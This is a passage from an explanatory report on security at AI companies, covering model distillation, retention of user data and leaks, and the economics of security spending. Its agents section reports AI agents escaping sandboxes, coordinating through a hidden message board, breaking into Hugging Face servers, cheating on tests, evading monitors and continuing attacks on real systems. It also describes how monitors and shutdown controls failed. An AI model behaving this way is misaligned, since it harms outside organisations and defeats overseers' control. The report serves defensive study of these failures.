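Secretly altering answers, as the agencies recommend, is the riskiest of these measures for honest customers. They would notice a blocked request and could complain, but they may put slightly worse code into a product without realising. The agencies would reserve this measure for requests that a company confidently judges malicious, according to *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers to suspected Chinese* (Hsiao, 2026), but even a few mistakes could lose Quillmere the trust of honest customers. The agencies also say that copiers test the quality of answers to detect such countermeasures, so copiers are more likely to notice altered answers than honest customers are.

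Copiers are paying customers, and Anthropic says it gave up meaningful revenue by turning away traffic that amounted to trillions of tokens. This gives other developers limited protection because copiers can switch to other models. Zhipu gave up trying to copy the hacking skills of Claude Fable, Anthropic's best generally available model, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's best model because it judged their safeguards weaker.

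A company can avoid most copying by not selling its best model to the public. Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it offers only to approved organisations. But few companies can afford to withhold every new model, and Interconnects doubts that any leading developer will soon stop selling API access. Quillmere could instead apply its strictest checks to its newest model and relax them as competitors catch up, since a rival gains little by copying what it can get elsewhere.

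## What data risks come from how AI companies make money?

A company that sells access to a model collects large amounts of text from its customers, and it often has a commercial reason to keep that text after the model has responded. Its security team can protect the stored data with encryption, access controls and alarms, but usually has less say over how much the company stores, because that depends on who pays for the service and what the company hopes to do with the data later.

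### From a typed message to a deleted one

Suppose someone on a free plan uploads a photo of a debt collector's letter and asks a chatbot what it means. The company has to process the letter to reply, but doesn't have to keep it.

Most companies keep users' chats, along with much other data. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), the company also collects account and payment details, rough location, device type, and records of which features the person uses. If a user uploads a phone's address book, OpenAI gets the contact details of people who have never used ChatGPT. Stored chats let the chatbot continue an old conversation or remember a preference, which gives people a reason to keep using it. Some of the data also goes to outside companies that host it, answer support requests, process payments and analyse web traffic. Those companies may use it only on OpenAI's instructions,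 but that restriction wouldn't stop an attacker who broke into one of them from misusing the data.

Google has reviewers, including contractors, check a sample of conversations with its Gemini chatbot and suggest better replies, which gives it better training material, according to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). Google disconnects chats from the user's account before contractors see them, but the text can still identify people. A debt collector's letter, for example, includes the debtor's name. Google warns users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see.

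Training on chats gives a company a reason to keep them much longer. In 2025 Anthropic began asking users of its consumer plans whether it could train on their chats, and it extended retention from 30 days to five years for those who agreed. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* cites better models and more accurate detection of scams and abuse as the reasons. Chats used for training are stored in training systems as well as the chat history, so researchers and any AI agents working on those systems may be able to access them.

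Advertising gives the company another use for the same conversation. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, for adults on its Free and Go plans. According to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*, its system chooses ads based partly on the current conversation, and can also use past chats and memories if the user has personalisation on. PPC Land reported that OpenAI had an internal target of $2.4 billion in advertising revenue for 2026.

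Advertisers receive totals such as views and clicks, and OpenAI says it never gives them chats or names. But an advertiser that aims an ad at conversations about debt can guess what a visitor who arrives through that ad was discussing. OpenAI limits this risk by keeping ads away from sensitive subjects such as health and politics. Advertisers may also tell OpenAI what people bought. The May 2026 text of OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) also allowed the company to share limited information with marketing partners to promote its own products on other sites.

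When a user deletes a chat, OpenAI and Anthropic both aim to remove it from their systems within 30 days, but the exceptions are broad. OpenAI can keep chats from banned accounts and copies it has already separated from the user's account for training. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* allows the company to keep chats that its safety systems flag as breaking the rules for two years, and the scores those systems assign for seven. Deletion keeps a chat out of future training, but it doesn't affect training already in progress or models already trained on the chat.

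### What different customers get

Business customers usually get stricter data protection terms than consumers. Some can get zero data retention, which means the AI company keeps neither the request nor the answer after processing it.

| Service | Does the company train on chats? | Do chats help choose ads? | How long does it keep chats? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free and Go | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, where ads run | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
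| ChatGPT Plus and Pro | Yes, unless the user opts out | No | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Gemini for consumers | Yes, while the Keep Activity setting is on | No, as of May 2026 | 18 months by default, or up to three years if a reviewer has read them |
| Claude for consumers | Only if the user allows it | No, under a pledge of February 2026 | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days, with up to five years in training systems if the user allows training |
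| OpenAI's API | Only if the customer opts in | No | Not at all, for eligible customers with zero data retention |
| Claude's strongest models for business | Only with the customer's permission | No | At least 30 days by default |

Companies can keep data longer than most of these retention periods if they receive a legal demand or suspect abuse. If a Gemini user turns off Keep Activity, Google keeps new chats for only 72 hours unless the user sends feedback.

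The longest retention periods in the table are linked to training and human review rather than advertising. Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads, yet its five-year retention limit is the longest. Google earns most of its money from ads, but in May it did not use Gemini chats to choose them. Advertising mainly adds new kinds of records, such as which ads a person hid and what they later bought.

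Paying for a service doesn't necessarily keep a user's data private either. ChatGPT Plus subscribers avoid ads but still have to opt out of training, and Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that OpenAI doesn't offer zero retention on any consumer plan. Individuals can change a few settings or leave, but they can't hold out for better terms the way a bank can before signing a contract.

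Retention periods matter for security because they determine how much data a thief can steal in one breach. If Quillmere, the fictional company from earlier sections, receives 10 million messages a day and deletes each after 72 hours, it holds 30 million at any time. At 30 days it holds 300 million, and at 18 months about 5.5 billion. At five years, the same security measures would have to protect more than 18 billion messages, about 60 times as many as at 30 days.

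### What a model can remember

A trained model can also reveal its training data, even after the company has deleted the original. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the actual next token in a text more likely. If a passage appears often enough in the training data, the model can become so likely to reproduce its exact wording that anyone who enters the opening gets the rest.

Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) measured how much text from books models had memorised in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. They gave models short extracts from books and calculated the probability that each model would produce the next 50 tokens word for word. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 42 per cent of the first Harry Potter book well enough to reproduce 50-token passages at least half the time. That requires an average probability of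 about 98.6 per cent for each token, since 0.986⁵⁰ is roughly one half.

Commercial chatbots have safeguards against this, but they don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues bypassed the safeguards of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, and got it to reproduce nearly 96 per cent of the same book almost verbatim. GPT-4.1, also now old, reproduced about 4 per cent before it refused to continue.

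A famous novel is easy for a model to memorise, because copies and quotations of it are all over the web. A debt collector's letter may appear in the training data only once, so a model is much less likely to memorise it, but it still could. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues recovered names, phone numbers and email addresses from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, although each appeared in only one training document. Companies have since tried to remove such details before training. OpenAI (2025) describes a filter that finds and masks personal information in training data.

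An attacker who wants one person's chats would do better to break into the database than to try to extract them from the model. Memorisation of training data becomes more serious if someone steals the weights, because the thief can make millions of attempts to extract it without refusals or usage limits.

### Three leaks

In January 2025, researchers at Wiz, a cloud-security company, checked about 30 of DeepSeek's internet-facing web addresses for unusual open connections. Within minutes they found a database that required no password. One table held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January, including readable chats and secret keys. Anyone who found the database could control it and might have been able to copy passwords and other files from the server.

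After Wiz reported the exposed database, DeepSeek quickly closed it. Wiz sells protection against this kind of mistake and so benefits from the publicity, but DeepSeek's quick fix suggests the problem was real. It is not publicly known whether anyone with malicious intent found the database first.

This case is only weak evidence that the business model creates the risk. Any chatbot company needs some logs to run its service, and a password would have prevented the exposure whatever DeepSeek's commercial plans were. Still, if DeepSeek had deleted its logs after three days, the open database would have held only three days of logs.

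The breach at Mixpanel is a better example. OpenAI used Mixpanel to analyze activity on its API website. On 9 November 2025 Mixpanel learned that an attacker had exported a dataset from its systems, and 16 days later it gave OpenAI a copy of the affected data. OpenAI told customers in a notice, reposted as *Open AI Third-party security incident*, that no chats, passwords, API keys or payment details had leaked. The attacker may have obtained names, email addresses, rough locations and browser details, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Drops Mixpanel After Security Incident Exposes Limited User Metadata*.

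The data stolen from Mixpanel is enough to write a convincing fake message to a developer who builds products on OpenAI's models, and a developer who falls for it may hand over a working API key. OpenAI's security team could not have stopped the break-in at Mixpanel, but OpenAI could have sent Mixpanel less data, since a company can study which pages people visit without attaching their names. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel after the breach.

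In the most recent leak, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, the company's AI agents sent data from internal training and testing systems to outside websites. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported that OpenAI had found 53 instances in which images people had put into ChatGPT ended up on image-hosting sites. The links were unlisted, and the hosting companies had removed most of the images before OpenAI disclosed the leak.

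How much harm this did is unclear. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) notes that the number could refer to 53 images or to 53 users who had each uploaded several. OpenAI declined to say whether the images showed real people, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. The images had passed through a filter meant to unlink them from their owners, but that doesn't help much if a picture shows someone's face or address.

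The Brussels Times wrote that the affected users had agreed to let OpenAI train on their data, whereas Mills wrote that they had not opted out. People can fail to opt out of a setting they have never heard of, so not opting out does not show that they agreed. Users who had opted out were not affected, and neither were business customers unless an administrator had opted in. OpenAI needed better controls on its agents, but the agents could post these images only because the company had kept the images for training.

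### When a court or regulator asks

A court can order a company to hand over stored chats, which exposes them without a security breach. In May 2025 a US magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to preserve chat records that it would otherwise have deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used their articles. The order covered ChatGPT's Free, Plus and Pro plans, including chats that users had deleted. OpenAI objected on privacy grounds, and its duty to preserve new chats ended that September. In January 2026 a district judge upheld a further order requiring OpenAI to give the publishers' side 20 million chats with identifying details removed.

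A court made OpenAI keep more data than it wanted to, so the business model was not the only cause in this case. But the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve.

OpenAI's policy also lets it share data with authorities without a court order in some cases, such as to prevent fraud or protect someone's safety. A security team should help design the process for handling these requests, because criminals can impersonate the police. Bloomberg reported in 2022 that Apple and Meta had given customer data to hackers who sent forged emergency requests. Quillmere would need to verify each request by calling the police on a known number before it released any data.

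Regulators are also looking at how the companies handle data. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, rather than users' chats. It could use them to check whether a company keeps its promises about deleting users' data and training on it. Possible penalties go beyond fines. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, a photo-storage company, to delete face-recognition models it had built with users' pictures.

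### Does safety require keeping the data?

AI companies have a good reason besides profit to keep data: it helps them detect misuse. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* argues that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread across several sessions and accounts, so a system that checks each request and then discards it will miss the pattern. Anthropic found the distillation campaigns against Claude by comparing accounts, which supports this argument. Stored records can also reveal that someone is using a customer's stolen password.

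Anthropic acted on this argument when it released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. It began keeping requests and answers for at least 30 days, including those of businesses that had zero retention on older models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies the same default to its later Fable and Mythos models. Many customers in regulated industries found the rule difficult to accept, although Anthropic says it never trains on business data without permission. This is the best counterexample to the claim that the business model determines how much a company stores, because Anthropic stored more data for safety reasons and risked losing sales.

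Commercial pressure then pushed the other way, when OpenAI used the issue in August to compete for the same customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a system that looks for patterns across requests while the content stays on the customer's servers, or on OpenAI's servers, encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. If the system finds a problem, OpenAI's staff learn its type and severity but can't read the conversation. Images flagged as possible child sexual abuse are an exception, because the law requires OpenAI to report them.

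Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers to develop a similar option that keeps the records in the customer's own cloud account. It also let eligible businesses go back to zero retention until the new system is ready.

Neither announcement gives figures for how much misuse these systems catch. The data is also still stored, but with customers. A thief would have to break into many stores instead of one, which is a real improvement, but some customers will guard theirs less well than Anthropic would. Under Anthropic's version, alerts from stored records go to the customer. This helps when an outsider has stolen the customer's password, but much less when the customer is misusing the model, although Anthropic's live checks on each request still apply in that case.

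The safety argument is therefore strong for keeping some data for a few weeks, but weaker for keeping ordinary chats for years, which mainly helps improve the product. Companies learn from chats what people want and where their models fail, but they can learn a lot from a sample. Google's reviewers read only a subset of chats, and Anthropic built competitive models before it asked consumers to let it keep their data for five years.

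The same AI company will keep a consumer's chats for years and not store a bank's at all, mostly because of what each customer is worth and can demand. The security team rarely negotiates these terms. But how a company makes money doesn't explain everything that happens to its data. DeepSeek left a database without a password, a judge overrode OpenAI's deletion schedule, and Anthropic put misuse detection ahead of some customers' wishes.

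Quillmere could change that by letting its security team refuse requests to keep new kinds of records. Any team making such a request would have to state the record's purpose and a deletion date. Product managers might object that they would lose useful training data, and they would sometimes be right. But every day they see the benefit of keeping chats, while most of the harm from a leak falls on the people who wrote them.

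## Can a company's own AI systems be a security threat?

A frontier AI company gives its AI agents much of the access an attacker would want. Agents need passwords and keys to write and test code, start training runs and search internal files. They often work for hours without anyone checking each step. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests, although nobody had told the models to attack those organisations.

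### How an agent resembles an insider

Suppose Quillmere, the fictional company from earlier sections, asks an agent to find out why a training run keeps crashing. The agent uses an engineer's key to read the training code and restart jobs. If the agent also opens a folder of unreleased research, the access system records a valid key and a permitted request, just as it would if a dishonest engineer opened the folder.

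Agents can also mishandle secrets. One of OpenAI's internal models published a researcher's access token in a public code repository while trying to cheat on a theorem-proving task, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The US government staffer who exposed xAI's models made almost the same mistake.

Long tasks make agents harder to supervise. In July 2026 OpenAI described a model that tried to upload code to GitHub from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep an agent's actions from affecting anything outside it. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the sandbox and then uploaded the code. Earlier models had stopped when the sandbox blocked them. Many controls approve or block one action at a time, so they can miss a long series of harmless-looking steps that together break a rule.

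The comparison with employees has limits because a company may run thousands of copies of one model, whereas an intelligence service has to recruit spies one at a time. The copies behave similarly, so a task that leads one of them to break a rule may lead many to do so. Requiring two approvals for a sensitive change is therefore less effective when both approvers are copies of the same model, since the second may well make the same mistake as the first. Agents also work quickly and through the night, when fewer staff are around to stop them.

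Fear of dismissal or prison deters many engineers from stealing files, but an AI agent has no job or freedom to lose. Vetting doesn't help much either, because it screens for motives such as debt, a grudge or ties to a rival, while an agent may break into a system only because that looks like a way to finish its task.

A company has some advantages over its agents that it lacks over its staff. It can read the reasoning an agent writes down as it works, test the same model thousands of times before trusting it, and shut down every copy. OpenAI was slow to use these advantages in July 2026.

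### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well several models could find and exploit software flaws. Such tests help it decide what safeguards a model needs before release. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the test had 898 tasks, 198 of which OpenAI's models had never solved. Agents that got stuck on these tasks kept trying. They found a way to leave each other messages on a shared internal service, got onto the internet through flaws in that service, and began looking for answers elsewhere. They guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have some.

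Between 10 and 13 July the agents got into Hugging Face, using login details they found exposed online and more flaws that nobody had known about. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, collected passwords and keys, read some private data and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours.

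METR, which evaluates AI models, investigated the incident with the safety group Redwood Research and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files (METR, 2026). Of these agents, 700 took part in the attack. RAND rated states far more capable than insiders at attacks that use many unknown flaws, so its insider rating would have badly understated what these agents could do.

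The break-in did not improve the agents' scores. Most had already found the right answer by cheating, but they had read online that the test also checked how an agent found its answer. OpenAI's version of the test did not check this.

Some agents wrote that the hacking was unethical and refused to join in. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's servers because nobody had authorised it. When a different agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline, the first took this as permission and went ahead. An outside attacker who planted a similar message might be able to steer a company's agents in the same way.

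OpenAI missed several chances to stop the agents earlier. In late May an internal team noticed an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the agents' activity, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. In early July the agents overloaded the shared service and knocked it offline. OpenAI removed their access and resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

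Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI discovered its own role only after an alert on 19 July about odd activity inside its research network, where agents had gained administrator access to a group of servers. On 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face login details among the agents' files and linked the agents to the break-in.

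OpenAI had AI monitors that read agents' reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The monitors it had in July would probably have done worse, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the incident.

After the incident, OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and locked away the weights of the main model involved. It shut down all known work using that family of models by 23 July, but on 29 July it found another version still running. It has since isolated its test environments more strictly. It also requires monitoring of agents' reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, uses tools in reinforcement learning or testing. When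 a severe alert comes in, staff are expected to pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. Under that rule, the staff on call in June would have had to establish this to let the test continue.

### Anthropic's four incidents

After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic checked about 141,000 records of its own hacking tests. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed three cases in which a Claude model had broken into real systems. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January, which it had missed in its first search.

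In each test, Claude had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a secret. The instructions said that Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error gave it access.

| Model | What it did | How it treated signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database | Repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation |
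| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the test |
| An internal research model | Broke into the accounts of unrelated organisations | Decided it was in a replica of the internet, then realised its mistake and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic has not yet studied this case in depth |

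In July Anthropic described the first three cases as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to believe that the real targets were part of the exercise. By September it had changed its view, and it now attributes the incidents to two faults in the models: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence in ways that justify carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing a task even when that could do harm).

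Anthropic changed its view partly because of follow-up tests. It reran Mythos 5 from various points in the original test, with clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much as before, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Other copies of Mythos 5, shown the same evidence one piece at a time, were much more likely to recognise a real system. The internal research model may also have stopped by luck, since it continued its attack in most repeat runs.

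Newer models are less willing to take harmful actions, but the problem remains. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about applying these results to the real internet.

In some ways these incidents were milder than the one at Hugging Face. Each run involved a single copy of Claude working on its assigned exercise, and Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything.

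The same outside partner built all the tests in which these incidents occurred. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) traces the first three to a wrong setting in a third party's test environment. A vendor like this runs unreleased models with their hacking safeguards switched off, so an AI company should vet it as carefully as it would a cloud provider. If the vendor works for several AI companies, one wrong setting can expose them all, and each may learn only about its own cases. Anthropic encouraged other AI companies to check their tests too. It now sets requirements that partners must meet before running its unreleased models without those safeguards.

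### Tens of thousands of incidents

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 26 September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The count included any step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as bypassing a safeguard, setting up a message board or trying to avoid a monitor, even if the attempt failed. Most of the incidents had caused no known harm outside the companies, but some that OpenAI disclosed that month had, such as the leak of 53 images from ChatGPT users.

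Some of the incidents came from deliberate stress tests, in which staff try to make a model misbehave. Mills's unnamed sources did not say how many. The share matters because bad behaviour in routine work is more worrying than the same behaviour in a test designed to provoke it.

Frontier AI companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, so even a low rate of misbehaviour produces many incidents. For example, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in one set of tests. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts. But the model could finish those tasks only by escaping, so the rate in ordinary work is probably lower.

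Serious incidents appear to be rare. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work, including training and many kinds of tests, and found no case as serious as the four it had already disclosed. The search could have missed some cases, because Claude reviewed only the records that automated filters flagged.

Failed escape attempts still matter to a security team. If one attempt in 10,000 succeeds, then about three will succeed in 30,000 attempts. Quillmere should therefore record failed attempts and fix the weaknesses they reveal, as it would after a failed break-in.

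### Stopping the agents

*OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's repairs after the Hugging Face incident were not enough. On 20 September, an internal research model got out of a training environment with restricted internet access and contacted an outside chatbot for help with a research question.

This escape was much less harmful than the one in July, but it exposed a serious fault. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the model kept running for about two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

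OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks in August. After the September escape, it stopped training its most capable models, testing them, and using them with tools. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* sets out the safeguards it now applies from research to release.

OpenAI's most advanced models no longer have live internet access during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*. This makes training less realistic for models that will later have to use the web. OpenAI also had its strongest models attack the new barriers, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*. The models found ways to escape hardened sandboxes, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that were meant to be isolated. OpenAI will need to repeat these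 tests as its models improve, since newer models may get past barriers that stopped earlier ones.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. The system is also designed to stop the models' output if it goes down. This should prevent another delay of two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only when a person or an automated system decides to intervene. In September about 18 minutes passed before anyone acknowledged the alert, and in June the staff on call chose not to stop the test. Monitors can also miss incidents. Anthropic found that some of its newer monitors would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake.

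### Security, training or plain misconfiguration?

Some security specialists think these incidents mostly show the need for ordinary good practice. *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar's article for the security company Sophos, argued that the incidents were more about containment than about a new kind of attacker. There is good evidence for this view. Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. At OpenAI, many tasks shared the same login details for the internal service that the agents abused, a well-known mistake.

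But at Hugging Face, the agents got past working controls by exploiting previously unknown flaws. In August, the UK's AI Security Institute also reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet, without any misconfiguration, during a test that deliberately included internet access. Agents that do useful work will often need some access to real systems, so a company can't rely on isolation alone.

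Another view is that the problem comes from how companies train their models. OpenAI found that attempts to search for hidden files and probe network settings became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident. Training had rewarded this behaviour. OpenAI is now rewarding models for stopping, or asking for help, when a task is broken or impossible.

Better training is the only one of these remedies that makes agents less likely to try to break out, and it seems to have helped with the newer Claude models. But a model that takes harmful actions in about 30 per cent of simulated cases still needs strong outside controls. Anthropic's checks before release also did not reveal that Mythos 5 might behave this way. The company delayed training its next model in November partly to improve security, so it evidently does not expect better training to be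 enough.

A security plan should cover the company's own agents even if the fault lies in how they were trained. Companies already plan for employees who click on malicious links despite being taught not to, and a threat model can include honest mistakes and equipment failures as well as attackers. Leaving agents to the researchers who train them is also risky in practice. When agents knocked out OpenAI's shared service in July, the people leading the response did not know about the message board that another team had noticed in May. If someone had been responsible for treating that board as a security breach, OpenAI might have stopped the tests before the agents reached Hugging Face.

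Quillmere could start by giving each agent its own login, limited to one task and valid for a few hours. Its security team could be allowed to stop any run without asking the researchers who need the results, and could practise doing so. Quillmere should also keep agents from changing the systems that monitor them.

Some protections are easy to add. OpenAI found that adding the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT could make them more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same hacking test. But a company can't always leave such protections on when it measures a model's full hacking ability, because they may hide what the model can do. Quillmere should therefore run those tests on its most isolated systems and have someone ready to stop them at any hour.

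## Why might companies spend too little on security?

Some of the failures in earlier sections would have been cheap to prevent. OpenAI did not run its existing monitors on the tests that led to the break-in at Hugging Face, and DeepSeek left a database open without a password. Carelessness partly explains these failures, but economists have also found reasons a company that understands the risks may still spend less on security than everyone else would want.

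### Harm that falls on other people

An externality is a cost of a decision that falls on people other than the decision-maker, such as air pollution. *Information Security Economics*, by Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore, credits Camp and Wolfram with applying the idea to insecure computers in 2000. Someone who connects a badly protected PC to the internet does not bear the full cost, because attackers can use the PC to harm others. Camp and Wolfram proposed a market in vulnerability credits, modelled on the carbon market.

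*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) argued that bad incentives cause at least as much insecurity as bad technology, and gave fraud at cash machines as one example. When an American customer disputed a withdrawal, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those three countries became careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud. American banks spent less on security but had much less fraud, because they spent the money more effectively. The comparison covers only four countries, whose banks may have differed in other ways, but it suggests that liability affects how well a company spends its security budget as well as how much it spends.

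For an AI company, the size of the externality depends on the attack. If someone sabotages a training run at Quillmere, the fictional company from earlier sections, Quillmere pays for most of the damage and has good reason to prevent it. If someone copies Quillmere's model weights, the company still has them and can go on selling access. If a foreign intelligence service runs the copy on a closed network, Quillmere may not lose any customers. If a gang uses the copy to break into hospitals, the harm falls mainly on the hospitals and their patients.

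When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026, it told investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, so other people would bear most of a loss on that scale.

Anthropic has a legal duty that might reduce underspending on security. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose. Its directors can therefore legally spend more on security than would maximise profit. However, the duty doesn't specify how much they should spend, and under Delaware law only stockholders with large enough holdings can sue to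 enforce it.

### Security that buyers cannot see

A company might still spend more if customers rewarded it for being secure, but customers rarely know which companies are secure. George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for used cars. Suppose a town has 100 good used cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Only the sellers know which cars are good, so buyers offer the average of $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers notice that only bad cars are for sale, the price falls to $1,000. Anderson applied the same argument to security products.

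A bank choosing an AI supplier can compare prices, speed and test scores. It can't easily see how many people at Quillmere are able to copy the weights, or whether anyone reads the security alerts. If Quillmere spends an extra $100 million on security and raises its prices to pay for it, the bank may choose a rival that makes the same promises without the extra spending. Companies don't always tell customers about breaches, either. OpenAI's customers learned of the 2023 intrusion from the press more than a year later.

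Independent inspection could help, but Anderson warned that it matters who pays the inspector. Under an older American scheme, the government evaluated products it would rely on itself. A later European scheme had vendors pay for the evaluation, which encouraged them to look for the evaluator who would ask the fewest questions. An AI company that hires its own auditor has the same incentive.

Even a well-informed bank might not pay for all the security that matters. It cares about its own data and about keeping its service running, but it has much less reason to pay Quillmere to keep the model weights away from a foreign government.

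### Defences with one weak part

Some kinds of protection are only as good as the weakest contribution to them, which economists call the weakest-link rule. Suppose Quillmere, its cloud provider and a testing company each hold a copy of the weights, and a thief's chance of success is 5 per cent at Quillmere, 10 per cent at the cloud provider and 30 per cent at the testing company. A well-informed thief would target the testing company, so the chance of theft would still be 30 per cent if Quillmere spent millions to reduce its own figure from 5 to 1 per cent.

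In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) recounts how Chinese hackers stole many of the designs for the F-35, an American fighter aircraft, by breaking into some of the less secure companies on the project and using that access to reach others. The US government had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property and badly wanted to protect it.

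The rule can discourage the stronger companies from spending, since their money achieves little until the weakest one improves. It encourages the weakest company to spend, because nobody else's spending can make up for its neglect. Quillmere may therefore get more protection by paying for the testing company's security, or by taking back the copy, than by adding another control of its own.

The same problem exists inside a single company, because a defender has to find every serious flaw while an attacker needs only one. Anderson imagined a program with a million flaws, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. An attacker who tests it for 1,000 hours a year finds about one. A defender who tests it for ten million hours finds about 10,000, or 1 per cent of the total, so the attacker's flaw is probably not among them. (Anderson gives 100,000 and 10 per cent, which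 appears to be an arithmetic error. The corrected figures make his argument stronger.) He noted some solutions, such as making a single repair that removes thousands of similar flaws, or keeping the critical part of the system small enough to check completely. A company that confines its weights to a few simple servers uses the second method.

### Work that leaves nothing to show

A year without a breach may mean that the security team did excellent work, or that nobody attacked. A research group, by contrast, can point to a better model, so a manager who compares the two teams' budgets may well cut the security budget.

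Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, studied how this affects companies over time, using more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries such as cars, chemicals and semiconductors. Managers who missed a production target first asked people to work longer hours. When staff could not work any more hours, they skipped maintenance and training. Output rose immediately, and the machines did not break down for a while, a delay Repenning and Sterman call a "grace period". When the machines started to fail, the company fell further behind its target, so staff had even less time for maintenance.

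An engineer at Quillmere who is rushing to release a model might likewise put off replacing old keys or removing the access of people who have changed teams. The release goes out on time, and nothing bad happens that month. The case studies were about production and product development rather than security, and the comparison may understate the problem. A machine that nobody maintains will wear out, but an old key may go unnoticed for years, so a company can neglect security for much longer before learning that this was a mistake.

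### How much should a company spend?

It would be wasteful to spend without limit. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, worked out where a company should stop, and Active Cyber (2026) reports that their model is still a widely used benchmark. It has four quantities:

- z is the extra money the company spends on security.
- v is the chance that an attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra.
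- L is the loss from a successful attack. Gordon and Loeb multiply it by the chance that someone attacks at all, but the example below assumes that an attack is certain.
- a measures how effective the spending is.

In one version of the model, spending z reduces the chance of a breach from v to v/(az + 1). Each extra dollar therefore helps a little less than the one before. The company's total expected cost is the expected loss plus the spending:

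vL/(az + 1) + z

The company should keep spending until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. That happens when vLa/(az + 1)² = 1, which gives

z = (√(vLa) − 1)/a

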